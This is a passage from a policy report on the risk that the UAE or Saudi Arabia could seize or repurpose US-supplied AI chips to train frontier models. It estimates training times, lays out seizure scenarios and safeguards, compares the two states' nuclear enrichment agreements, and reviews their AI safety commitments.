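If a later president cut off new shipments, chips already in the Gulf would stay there. A state with enough of them on its territory could seize those that foreign companies use, or stop renting out its own, and train a frontier model with them.

In arms control, a state has latent capability when it has the means to build something it has renounced or is forbidden to build, but has not built it. Breakout is a quick move from that position to building it, in breach of an agreement or contract. Both terms come from debates about nuclear weapons and uranium enrichment. The UAE has renounced enrichment, while Saudi Arabia has refused to do so. In computing, latent capability is a large cluster and people who can use it, and breakout is a training run that breaches the host's commitments.

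### How long a run would take

The fastest of Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data from one another. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for each of G42 and Humain would together manage

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

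The training time is the size of a run divided by this speed. The table shows it for a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and for one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is commonly put at a round 100,000 chips, though it would hold 60,000 to 86,000 at the power per chip in Humain's latest order. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* gives the figure of 2.5 million chips for the full 5 GW campus.

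| Cluster | Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that trained K2-V2 | 3,200 H200s | 9 days | 12 years |
| Humain's first Blackwell chips under its October order | 6,000 | 46 hours | 2.6 years |
| G42's or Humain's 2025 approval | 35,000 | 8 hours | 165 days |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW, low estimate | 60,000 | 5 hours | 96 days |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW, round figure | 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days |
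| The full Abu Dhabi campus | 2.5 million | 7 minutes | 2 days |

Monthly inspections would come too late to stop any of these clusters from passing the MIRI ceiling. A training run the size of Grok 4's would leave more time to react, except at the full campus, most of which has not been built.

These times cover one successful run on chips that all work and sit close together. Developers also run many experiments, and some large runs fail. If the experiments and failed runs took three times as much computing as the final run, 35,000 chips would need 660 days and 100,000 chips about 230. The state would also need training data and people who can rescue a failing run. Such people are scarce in both countries.

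Meanwhile, frontier AI keeps advancing. If the leading companies tripled their computing power every year, it would grow about sevenfold in 660 days. Grok 4 was already 17 months old in December 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, 35,000 chips would cost $1.75 billion, about 0.26% of that spending. Neither state could catch up with these companies by seizing one data centre, though it might if an agreement had stopped them from advancing.

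A government might also want something smaller than a frontier model. CSIS warns that countries could use chips meant for civilians to start military programmes or strengthen authoritarian rule. It mentions Abu Dhabi's Falcon Eye and Dubai's Oyoon, surveillance systems that analyse pictures from thousands of cameras. Extending such systems would take far less computing than matching Grok 4, so the training times above are a poor guide to how soon a state could extend them.

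### Who owns and runs the machines

One company can own the building, another the chips, and a third the accounts and cryptographic keys that control the chips. G42's Khazna is building Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, according to the partners' May 2025 announcement. Core42, G42's other computing business, operates chips in Khazna's data centres and in others in America and Africa, according to SemiAnalysis. Abu Dhabi could not use the chips in America in a breakout, because Washington could shut them down.

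| Site | Building | Chips | Operator | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Khazna | Owner not public | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's capacity in the UAE | Khazna, at least in part | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and its customers |
| G42's own chips in the UAE | Khazna, presumably | G42 | Core42 | G42's customers, including ministries |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | DataVolt | Terms not public | DataVolt runs the site | Nebius, if it signs |
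| Cohere's planned cluster, Saudi Arabia | Not public | Humain, presumably | Not public | Cohere |

The missing entry for Stargate UAE matters a good deal. A 2025 Just Security article suggested that Washington might fear "a single national project coming to aggregate all the chips on site", especially if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies had only an exclusive right to rent their part. If the UAE then stopped honouring a lease, it would be using machines that its own company had bought. Taking chips that OpenAI owned would be expropriation.

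### Open seizure

Soldiers could occupy a data centre in an afternoon, but that would not give them its passwords and keys. The American operator would lock its accounts and erase what it could still reach. Engineers with physical possession of the machines could probably reinstall the software and rebuild the network controls, perhaps in weeks or months. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have tried it on a cluster of this size.

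OpenAI would notice within minutes, because its machines would drop off its network. If *T* is the time needed to restore the cluster and train the model, *D* the time until Washington notices, and *R* the time it then needs to stop the run, the breakout succeeds if

T < D + R.

With *D* close to zero, the outcome depends on *R*. Refusing to sell new chips would not shorten *R*. To do that, Washington would have to disable the machines remotely, sabotage or bomb them, or pressure the host government into giving up.

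Withholding repairs and technical support would slow the run but might not end it. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, nearly half of them caused by faulty chips or memory. At that rate, 35,000 chips would have about 2,700 interruptions in 165 days, or one every hour and a half. A good team can restart the run automatically and take spare parts from other racks. But both states rely on foreign staff, many of whom might leave after a seizure. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia might therefore keep more of its staff, although the UAE has the better laboratories.

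The strongest deterrents are the other things the host could lose. Both states depend on American missile defences, and Abu Dhabi's government also runs much of its daily business on American software. Marks's *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* describes TAMM, a platform for 950 public services that runs on Microsoft's cloud and G42's technology and handles over 10 million transactions a year. TAMM has cut visits and other offline dealings with the government by 90%, so losing Microsoft would quickly disrupt ordinary life. At the assumed price, the chips in the first 200 MW would cost $3–4.3 billion. The American shares that Washington could freeze are worth far more, since MGX's gain on Anthropic alone was about $20 billion. Saudi Arabia has fewer American shares to lose, but its lenders would probably stop financing Humain.

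These threats deter only while Washington has something left to withhold. Just Security's 2025 article suggests that the Gulf states might try to seize the chips if they thought the United States was breaking the bargain, or if AI became so important that they felt they had to control it. A state that had already lost its chip supply, access to models and American protection would have much less reason to hold back. If Washington imposed all its penalties at once over a smaller dispute, it would therefore make seizure more likely.

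### Quiet use of the local share

G42 and Humain could also train a model on chips they already own. Under the 2025 plan, G42 was to get 100,000 chips a year, which would be enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in two months if they were all in one place. G42 has received far fewer chips than planned.

Reserving chips instead of renting them out would probably cost the host less than any other route. At $3 per chip-hour, using 35,000 chips for 165 days would mean forgoing about $416 million in rent, which Abu Dhabi could easily afford. The host would not need to use force or evict tenants. Sheikh Tahnoon could reserve the machines for MBZUAI or a ministry without announcing it.

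Outsiders might not notice the training until the laboratory released the model, if it ever did. A long training job on Core42's machines could look like an ordinary customer's. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold, but not what they are computing. Microsoft is G42's biggest customer, according to SemiAnalysis, and has a seat on its board, so it might hear of a project that took up most of G42's chips. A sudden shortage of machines for other customers would also be a sign of such a project.

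The reporting requirements in the November 2025 approvals should help Washington notice if a host turned the computing power to its own use. But Just Security points out that G42 can now buy chips without such conditions, which leaves the US government with less visibility and legal authority in the UAE. If Washington did discover an unwelcome project, it could let G42's exemption expire in April 2027 and stop further sales.

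The published terms allow G42 to do a large run on its own chips, so the run would count as breakout only if a restraint agreement or an unpublished condition forbade it. This is also why the quiet route is the most likely of the three.

Saudi Arabia is less able than the UAE to turn hosted computing power to its own use. Humain still needs a licence for each order, so the US government can ask questions before every delivery. If Humain took machines back for its own use, it would also break the customer contracts that its lenders rely on. The crown prince could order it to do so anyway, but he would have to replace the lost rent. Humain's first 6,000 chips could pass the MIRI ceiling in two days, so taking back machines matters more under a low limit than in a race to the frontier.

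### Ordering the operator to comply

A host country could also use its law to order an operator to give a ministry priority on its machines in an emergency, or to hand over data, logs or a model's parameters. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists such powers among the main risks of building abroad, and notes that even close allies may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. Brookings has not yet compared the laws of individual countries, so the paper does not establish what Emirati or Saudi law allows.

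Khazna or DataVolt would have little choice but to obey, because the government can reach everything they run at these sites. OpenAI or Microsoft could refuse, shut down its systems remotely and fly its staff home, though local employees might face arrest. The operator would know about the order at once and would probably tell Washington within days, even if told to keep it secret. Washington could then withhold the same things as after a seizure, but the host could claim that it was only applying its laws, which might make other governments slower to support sanctions.

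American export law leaves a gap in the UAE. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register covers transfers of chips within the UAE as well as shipments to it, but exempts transfers to government agencies, the armed forces and G42. If the UAE ordered OpenAI to give its chips to the army, the transfer itself would need no American licence, although a transfer to ADNOC would. Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, so a similar transfer there would probably break the terms of a licence.

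Both states have proposed "digital embassies", which CSIS describes as sites where foreign governments and firms control their data and systems under their own national laws. This would remove the host's legal basis for an order. But the protection would depend on the host's promise not to use its powers over the site, and a government willing to break a lease could break that promise too. Digital embassies would mostly protect tenants from routine demands by police or regulators.

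### What analysts conclude

Brookings asks which machines and tasks can go to which countries and on what terms, and does not conclude that frontier computing should stay in the United States. It thinks the answer depends on who operates the site, what it runs and how closely the host's aims match America's. Its August paper only sets out questions for nine months of further work, so it is better evidence of what worries policy researchers than of how likely each risk is.

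Brookings worries about dependency as well as seizure. If American companies could not easily replace their foreign clusters, the host could use the clusters as leverage in a dispute without seizing them. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, though it doubts that AI data centres will ever be so concentrated. For now the comparison overstates the Gulf's leverage. OpenAI could lose 200 MW in Abu Dhabi and carry on, but losing several gigawatts would be much harder. An American official cited by Just Security thought in 2025 that the most powerful training site of 2029 could be in the UAE. That looks less likely after the delays and the war.

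Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment has repeatedly warned against concentrating American computing in the Gulf, according to Marks, and wrote with his colleague Chris Chivvis about the danger from drones. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, agreed that the Abu Dhabi plan would give approved Emirati entities the chips they needed, according to The National (2025). Heim and Winter-Levy also visited a G42 data centre for CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which they wrote with two colleagues. G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this, but doubted whether such standards would be enough against governments as AI improves. Commercial security is also designed mainly to keep out thieves and hackers, and offers much less protection against the host.

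Supporters of the deals think they instead give the United States control over the hosts. War on the Rocks calls the arrangement "capital plus compliance" and argues that it aligns the host's technology with American security preferences. On this view, a network of American-backed data centres and cloud controls can do some of what military bases used to do, and whoever builds first sets the standards. The supporters are probably right about the next few years, when both states will need new chips, software and protection. Their argument would be weaker under an agreement that limited new chips, because installed machines would then keep their value for longer.

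CNAS (2025), a Washington defence policy institute, takes a middle position, recommending more secure data centres in the Gulf but with safeguards to keep either state from overtaking the United States in computing. It also recommends giving partner countries good AI applications so that they have less reason to want frontier-scale computing of their own. That suits ADNOC, which already buys what it needs from OpenAI, but it would not reassure a ruler whose main fear is that Washington could withdraw the applications.

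### Safeguards on sites and chips

An American operator makes seizure harder because it controls access to the machines and can see what they are doing. This doesn't protect chips that G42 or Humain runs itself. Turning G42 into an American company would partly solve that problem, and EnterpriseAM mentions a milder option, a separate board that would put only the most sensitive parts of the business under American control. Either would hurt G42's sales of sovereign AI. Andrew Leber of Tulane University says that American ownership would "fatally compromise the core pitch", since American investigators with a warrant can reach an American company's data anywhere.

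American operators would be of limited use for verifying a restraint agreement. China would have no reason to trust OpenAI's word that it was not training a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi. The operator's records could still help if inspectors from several countries had access to them.

Continuous inspection like that in the MIRI draft would serve both purposes if it covered what the chips do as well as how many there are. Inspectors would also need common rules to apply. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. A standard for the Gulf would have to treat the building's owner as a possible attacker.

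Location checks are simpler. A chip answers a coded message from a server whose position is known, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less puts the chip within roughly 200 km. The check would reveal a smuggled H100, which Brookings notes is small enough to carry off, but a chip seized in place would still pass. For a restraint agreement, the checks would be a cheap way to keep a chip register up to date.

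Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working without regular authorisation, which would deal with seizure directly. In the inequality above, *R* would fall to the time until the next authorisation was due. If that was a week, a run of 165 days could not finish unless the host's engineers defeated the lock. But whoever issues the authorisation could also shut down the computing that the host's ministries and hospitals use. A government that already fears losing access would see this as proof, and might buy Chinese chips instead. An agreement could divide the authority among several states, so that none could cut off the Gulf alone.

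The last option is to train models in the United States and use computing power abroad only to run them. Brookings explains that this would disadvantage American companies fairly little, because answers arrive faster when the machines are near the users, while training can happen almost anywhere. Existing plans in the UAE mostly fit this division, but in Saudi Arabia Cohere intends to develop its next models on its cluster. Enforcing the rule would require physical limits, such as slower links between groups of chips, and inspectors to check that nobody had replaced the links. The same checks would help to verify an agreement that banned large training runs but allowed inference. They would also have to cover research, because Brookings treats inference for developing new models as sensitive too.

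Even if training stays at home, a foreign site that runs a finished frontier model normally holds that model's parameters, and anyone who copies them gets the capability without any training. IAPS describes parameters as expensive to produce but easy to use once stolen, though their size, around a terabyte, makes them hard to copy out over a network unnoticed. A host with soldiers in the building would not need the network, but it would still need to defeat the encryption, perhaps by reading the parameters from the memory of running machines. For a state with few experienced researchers, stealing a model this way could be more attractive than training one.

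## The UAE renounced uranium enrichment and Saudi Arabia refused to

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have both had to decide whether to give up uranium enrichment, which can produce material for nuclear weapons. In 2009 the UAE promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium at home, and it now runs four nuclear reactors. Saudi Arabia refused for years to make the same promise. In July 2026 it signed an agreement that leaves open the possibility of enrichment, but it still has no nuclear power stations. These decisions are useful evidence of how each state might respond if asked to give up training frontier AI, although uranium and AI differ in important ways.

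### One plant, two products

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Power reactors usually need fuel with 3–5%, and bomb makers prefer about 90%. To raise the share, an enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so the plant passes the gas through many of them in sequence. An operator who wants bomb material can send reactor-grade uranium through again or connect the centrifuges differently.

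Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If a plant turns *F* kg of uranium into *P* kg of product and *W* kg of waste, with uranium-235 shares of *f*, *p* and *w*, the work is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The table applies this to three batches that each contain 0.9 kg of uranium-235. It assumes that the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves waste that is 0.3% uranium-235.

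| Uranium-235 share | Size of batch | Work units | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 18 kg | 130 | 67% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 4.5 kg | 172 | 89% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1 kg | 193 | 100% |

A state with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done about two-thirds of the work needed to make bomb material. If the uranium is enriched to 20%, it has done almost nine-tenths. A civilian enrichment plant also has far more capacity than a weapon needs. A 1 GW reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching that much to 5% takes about 144,000 work units. Enough material for one bomb, counted as 25 kg of uranium-235, takes about 5,400 work units. A plant that fuels one reactor could make material for more than 20 bombs a year if its operator rearranged it.

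Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, is the other main way to get material for a bomb. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans most states from building nuclear weapons but lets them enrich and reprocess for peaceful purposes under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. A state that promises not to do either gives up something the treaty allows.

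### What the UAE gave up and got

The UAE announced in a 2008 policy paper that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and would buy its fuel abroad. It made this commitment binding in its 123 agreement on nuclear cooperation with the United States, which President Obama sent to Congress in May 2009. Yousef Al Otaiba, who now defends the UAE's reliance on American AI, was already its ambassador in Washington then.

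The agreement lets the United States end nuclear cooperation if the UAE has "sensitive nuclear facilities" or otherwise engages in enrichment or reprocessing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). The UAE also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access to a country's sites and information. The United States would not export nuclear technology until the protocol was in force, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-331*.

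These promises helped overcome American distrust. Stein (2009), in *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation*, mentioned lingering concerns about the UAE's human rights record, lax export controls and relationship with Iran, but thought Congress was unlikely to block the agreement. Washington had a similar worry about export controls when it began restricting chip sales to the Gulf in 2023.

In return, the UAE got the Barakah nuclear plant. A South Korean company built it, but the UAE needed American consent because the design included American technology. If the plant averages 90% of its 5.6 GW capacity, it produces about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of the country's electricity demand.

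The UAE probably gave up little by renouncing enrichment. It had no centrifuges, and a national enrichment plant isn't a sensible investment for four reactors when several foreign companies sell the fuel. It mainly lost an option that it might have wanted later. The UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* still promotes the decision as voluntary and as a "gold standard", so the country has also gained some prestige from it.

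### The equal-terms clause

The UAE secured a commitment from the United States that its terms for nuclear cooperation would be no less favourable than those Washington gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. The commitment followed a precedent in America's 1981 agreement with Egypt.

If another state gets better terms, the UAE can ask Washington for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement, but it does not automatically gain the right to enrich. Washington would have to agree to any change, Congress would presumably review it, and the UAE would remain bound by its current terms until then.

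Once Saudi Arabia's agreement takes effect, it would almost certainly entitle the UAE to such talks, because it neither bans enrichment nor requires Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. The UAE does not appear to have asked for them yet. It may still not want to enrich uranium, since it can buy fuel and values its reputation, but it could use the clause to ask for something else.

### How Saudi Arabia held out

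Saudi Arabia's position was at first fairly close to the UAE's. It signed a memorandum on civilian nuclear cooperation with the Bush administration in 2008, and the US government said then that the kingdom intended to buy its nuclear fuel on the world market and not to pursue enrichment or reprocessing. That intention was not binding, and the kingdom later abandoned it.

Iran probably explains much of the change. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers let Iran keep enriching uranium at a low level. Shortly before the deal, Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former head of Saudi intelligence, said that the kingdom would want whatever Iran got. In March 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible". Two Saudi foreign ministers made similar remarks, in June 2018 and in 2022, according to the Arms Control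 Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for tighter limits on weapons.

Saudi Arabia's official reason for refusing to renounce enrichment is commercial. Energy minister Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted to "go for the full cycle" (de Guzman, 2026, *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). In 2023 he added that it planned to make fuel for its own use and for export. The business case looks weak because the kingdom plans only two large reactors so far, and the Arms Control Association cites a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency which found that mining Saudi uranium ore would be "severely uneconomic". Saudi Arabia would have more reason to insist on enrichment if it also wanted insurance against Iran, or equal standing with it.

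The Biden administration offered Saudi Arabia a security guarantee and help with nuclear power if it recognised Israel. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 and the wars that followed derailed that plan. The second Trump administration revived the nuclear part separately, and the two governments declared their negotiations complete during the crown prince's visit in November 2025.

By then Washington had dropped its main conditions. Marco Rubio had co-written a bill as a senator to make Saudi Arabia forgo enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol, but as secretary of state he helped send Congress an agreement that required neither. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that any agreement should meet the UAE's standard. In July 2026 he said the deal would benefit both the United States and Saudi Arabia, according to Cyprus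 Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026).

### What the Saudi agreement allows

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz signed it on 22 July, when the two governments announced it. It would last 30 years. It does not oblige the United States to provide enrichment technology, according to an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026).

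The two governments would first spend two years studying enrichment and the step before it, conversion, in which a plant turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. They could then agree in writing to enrich uranium covered by the agreement to 5%. They would need another joint study before they could agree to go higher, up to 20%. The text rules out transferring restricted data such as centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without showing Saudi staff how the machines work.

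| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Renounced | Possible by written agreement after a two-year joint study |
| Highest level | None | 5% at first, up to 20% after another study |
| Reprocessing | Renounced | Not banned, but US-supplied material needs American consent |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol | Extra IAEA inspections, limited to "covered sites" |
| Nuclear power, December 2026 | Four reactors, 5.6 GW | None |

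Inspectors could normally get access to a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. Saudi Arabia would also have to give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. The Additional Protocol would let inspectors demand access to a suspicious site elsewhere, but the safeguards agreement does not seem to. If a visit to a covered site left a question open, the three parties would consult on what to do next.

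Two confidential side letters accompany the agreement. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman who opposes it, says in *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal* (2026) that the classified part includes a blank page labelled "to be filled in later." The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study went against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would have to wait ten years before enriching alone or with another partner, but would not have to renounce enrichment permanently.

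### Has it taken effect?

Congress almost certainly received the agreement on 24 August. The administration's letter to the Speaker of the House has that date, and Reuters' *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) cites an official who said the agreement went to Congress that Monday. The Congressional Record noted its arrival on 27 August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, gives the date as 24 July, which is probably an error.

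Congress then has 90 days of session to object, not counting long recesses. To stop the agreement, both chambers would have to pass a resolution and then override a likely veto by two-thirds majorities. The agreement was not yet in force on 3 December, but AGSI expected it to take effect later that month. If the current Congress ended before the 90 days were up, the count would probably have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

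Even then, work might not start. On 23 July President Trump said the agreement was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE and other states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, but White House officials still insist on it. The IAEA's board must also approve the safeguards before any joint nuclear work begins.

In late September The Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies believed Saudi Arabia had not ruled out nuclear weapons. Congress had received the assessment in classified papers in August, according to UNN's *U.S. intelligence assesses that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out developing nuclear* (2026). The assessment adds little to what the crown prince said publicly in 2018, and not ruling out weapons is different from deciding to build them. The State Department, which helped prepare the papers, seemed more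 confident in Saudi guarantees. The Saudi government did not answer the newspaper's questions directly, but pointed to an earlier statement that its programme would be peaceful.

Democratic senator Jeff Merkley argued that a government with no interest in a bomb would have given up enrichment and accepted full inspections. But a government may refuse a permanent ban out of pride or as a bargaining tactic. The refusal still makes it harder for outsiders to tell these motives from an interest in weapons.

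### Critics and defenders

The Arms Control Association mainly objects that the safeguards cover the places where Americans and Saudis work together, while a secret programme would be somewhere else. It also doubts that a black-box arrangement would keep the enrichment technology from the Saudis. Saudi regulators might need technical information about the plant, and the kingdom could try to seize the plant if relations with the United States broke down, much as a host could seize a data centre. The association says the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

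The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation in Washington, objects to the whole bargain. It thinks the United States gets almost nothing in return and would come under pressure to defend Saudi nuclear sites. It also thinks Saudi Arabia could threaten to advance its programme to get further concessions. Cato adds that Iran, which still has nearly 1,000 pounds of uranium enriched to 60%, has less reason to accept limits while the United States offers Saudi Arabia, its rival, a route to enrichment.

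War on the Rocks (2026) published a more favourable analysis. Its writer had wanted Congress to seek changes in July but found the text better than press reports suggested. The joint study must consider the risk of weapons spreading as well as the commercial case. It also covers conversion, so the kingdom could not quietly stockpile uranium gas for a secret plant. The requirement to work with American suppliers effectively gives Washington a veto over Saudi projects. The writer admits that these protections depend on Saudi Arabia keeping its word and on how much it values working with the United States.

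The writer also points out that the IAEA reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 under the country's ordinary safeguards agreement, not the Additional Protocol. But Iran was voluntarily applying the protocol for much of the investigation, so inspectors had more access than the ordinary agreement required. The example therefore supports the critics at least as much as the defenders.

Defenders of the deal also say that Saudi Arabia could otherwise turn to Russia or China. The Arms Control Association replies that both countries already cooperate with the kingdom on nuclear matters, but neither has supplied it with enrichment technology and both would rather sell it fuel. The critics have the better argument on inspections, but if Washington had kept insisting on a permanent enrichment ban, it might have had no agreement and even less access.

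### What the two bargains suggest about AI

The UAE gave up uranium enrichment in return for access to foreign nuclear technology. It has since done something similar in AI, where G42 gave up Huawei's chips and later gained better access to American ones. In both cases Abu Dhabi accepted limits that Washington wanted and then presented itself as a model partner. The UAE could therefore plausibly give up training frontier AI models in return for a reliable supply of chips and models.

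But frontier training might be harder to give up than enrichment was. The UAE had no enrichment industry in 2009, whereas MBZUAI and TII already employ people to train models from scratch. Under a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, Abu Dhabi would have to scale back institutions it has spent years building.

Saudi Arabia resisted giving up uranium enrichment even though it had no enrichment capability and could not soon build one. It accepted restrictions, including a cap on enrichment, joint studies and a requirement for American consent, but each could later be lifted. The kingdom therefore seems to object more to permanent limits than to temporary ones. If it takes the same approach to AI, Humain's reliance on foreign developers is not enough reason to assume that the kingdom would readily sign a lasting ban.

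Another possible explanation for the Saudi refusal is that the US offer improved while Saudi Arabia waited, so any patient negotiator might have done the same. Waiting may have delayed Saudi reactors, although the kingdom's own planning was also slow, and an oil exporter could manage without them. A delay in getting chips would be more damaging, because a data centre that opens years late loses its customers, and Humain needs tenants before it can borrow. Saudi Arabia might therefore hold out for less time over AI than it did over uranium.

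The UAE accepted the stricter terms, and Saudi Arabia, which refused them, is now getting a more flexible deal. The UAE's choice was not a mistake, because it got its reactors many years earlier, but the next government that Washington asks to renounce something may decide to wait. Chip policy could also cause resentment over unequal terms, for example over Qatar's larger allowance, and no published chip agreement with the UAE or Saudi Arabia contains an equal-terms clause.

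### Where the comparison fails

The NPT recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. No treaty recognises a right to train frontier AI or sets out what the leading states owe to those that abstain. This could make renunciation easier, because a government would not be giving up a right it has defended for decades. It could also make fair terms harder to agree on, because the parties would have to work out from scratch what each side gives.

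Chips also have many more uses than centrifuges. The UAE could forbid enrichment plants and still run reactors on imported fuel, so inspectors mainly had to check that no such plant existed. A state that renounced frontier training would keep large clusters for inference and ordinary research, so inspectors would have to check how those clusters were used. AI may be easier to police in one respect, because a cluster large enough for frontier training needs a great deal of power, while a centrifuge plant can fit in a small building or underground.

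The UAE can rely on imported uranium fuel more easily than on imported AI. It can buy fuel from several countries and store enough for years. Only a few companies sell the most capable AI models, and the US government can cut off access overnight, as it did in June 2026. So although the UAE was content to import fuel, it could still be reluctant to depend on imported AI.

Physics also sets the dangerous level of enrichment, so it will be the same in 2040. But a fixed FLOP limit on AI training would allow more capable models each year as training methods improved.

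Finally, Iran's nuclear programme drove much of the Saudi demand for enrichment, but Iran is not close to having a frontier model, so Saudi Arabia has no dangerous neighbour to match in AI. It might compete with the UAE for prestige, but that is a much weaker reason to refuse an agreement than fear of an Iranian bomb. The kingdom could therefore be more flexible about AI than about uranium, unless Iran, Israel or another regional rival began to use advanced AI in ways that threatened it.

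## What terms each state would have reason to accept

Nobody seems to have asked the UAE or Saudi Arabia to renounce large training runs, as Washington asked both to renounce uranium enrichment. The AI declarations and commitments the two states have joined since 2023 are much less demanding, so they are better evidence of which kinds of rules the states like than of what they would give up.

### What they have already signed

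Both governments attended the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, and joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to study the risks together and develop their own policies to address them. The declaration sets no limits on AI and allows for different national approaches.

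At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, G42 and TII were among 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments are voluntary and cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Neither G42 nor TII had such a model in 2026, so signing has probably not restricted them. The commitments could matter more if the UAE joined a restraint agreement, because the signatories also agreed that their thresholds should fit international agreements their home governments had joined. No Saudi organisation signed. Humain did not exist yet, though its later partners Cohere and Mistral did sign.

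G42 published its framework in February 2025, according to Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025). G42 watches for models that could help people make biological weapons or automate cyberattacks, and an internal board oversees compliance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an American group that evaluates AI models, quotes the main rule, which is that G42 must restrict a model's release if it cannot make the model safe enough, and pause further development if it cannot protect the model well enough from theft. G42 could therefore keep developing a dangerous model as long as it protected the model well enough from theft.

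TII and the other Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by early 2025, but TII was not among the twelve companies that METR listed in December 2025 as having done so. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a British government press release, reports that TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said at the signing that the laboratory was committed to releasing its language models openly. Open release would make it hard to withdraw a model that later proved dangerous.

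By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the emphasis had moved from the dangers of AI to access to it. Ninety countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, the United States and China, endorsed the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The declaration is non-binding and mentions several voluntary schemes for sharing AI resources.

In June, Saudi Arabia told the UN on behalf of the Arab states that each country had a right to shape its own AI policy, and asked for more technology transfer, according to Okaz. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with this statement. Blocs negotiate the wording of such statements, so this one is only weak evidence of what either state would accept.

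Emirati officials have been more specific. In Geneva in July, Omar Al Olama urged governments to focus more on AI's effects and less on individual models, according to Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN* (2026). In October he called for a global agreement on autonomous weapons and complained that governments had not done enough to agree on guardrails, according to The National's *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (2026). The same month, Faisal Al Bannai said that "Nobody is going to slow down" and instead proposed independent testing, with more scrutiny for AI in places such as hospitals, according to Khaleej Times. Both men seem to prefer rules on testing and use to limits on training, so the UAE would probably accept mandatory tests before release more readily than a low limit on training FLOP.

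### An invented portfolio

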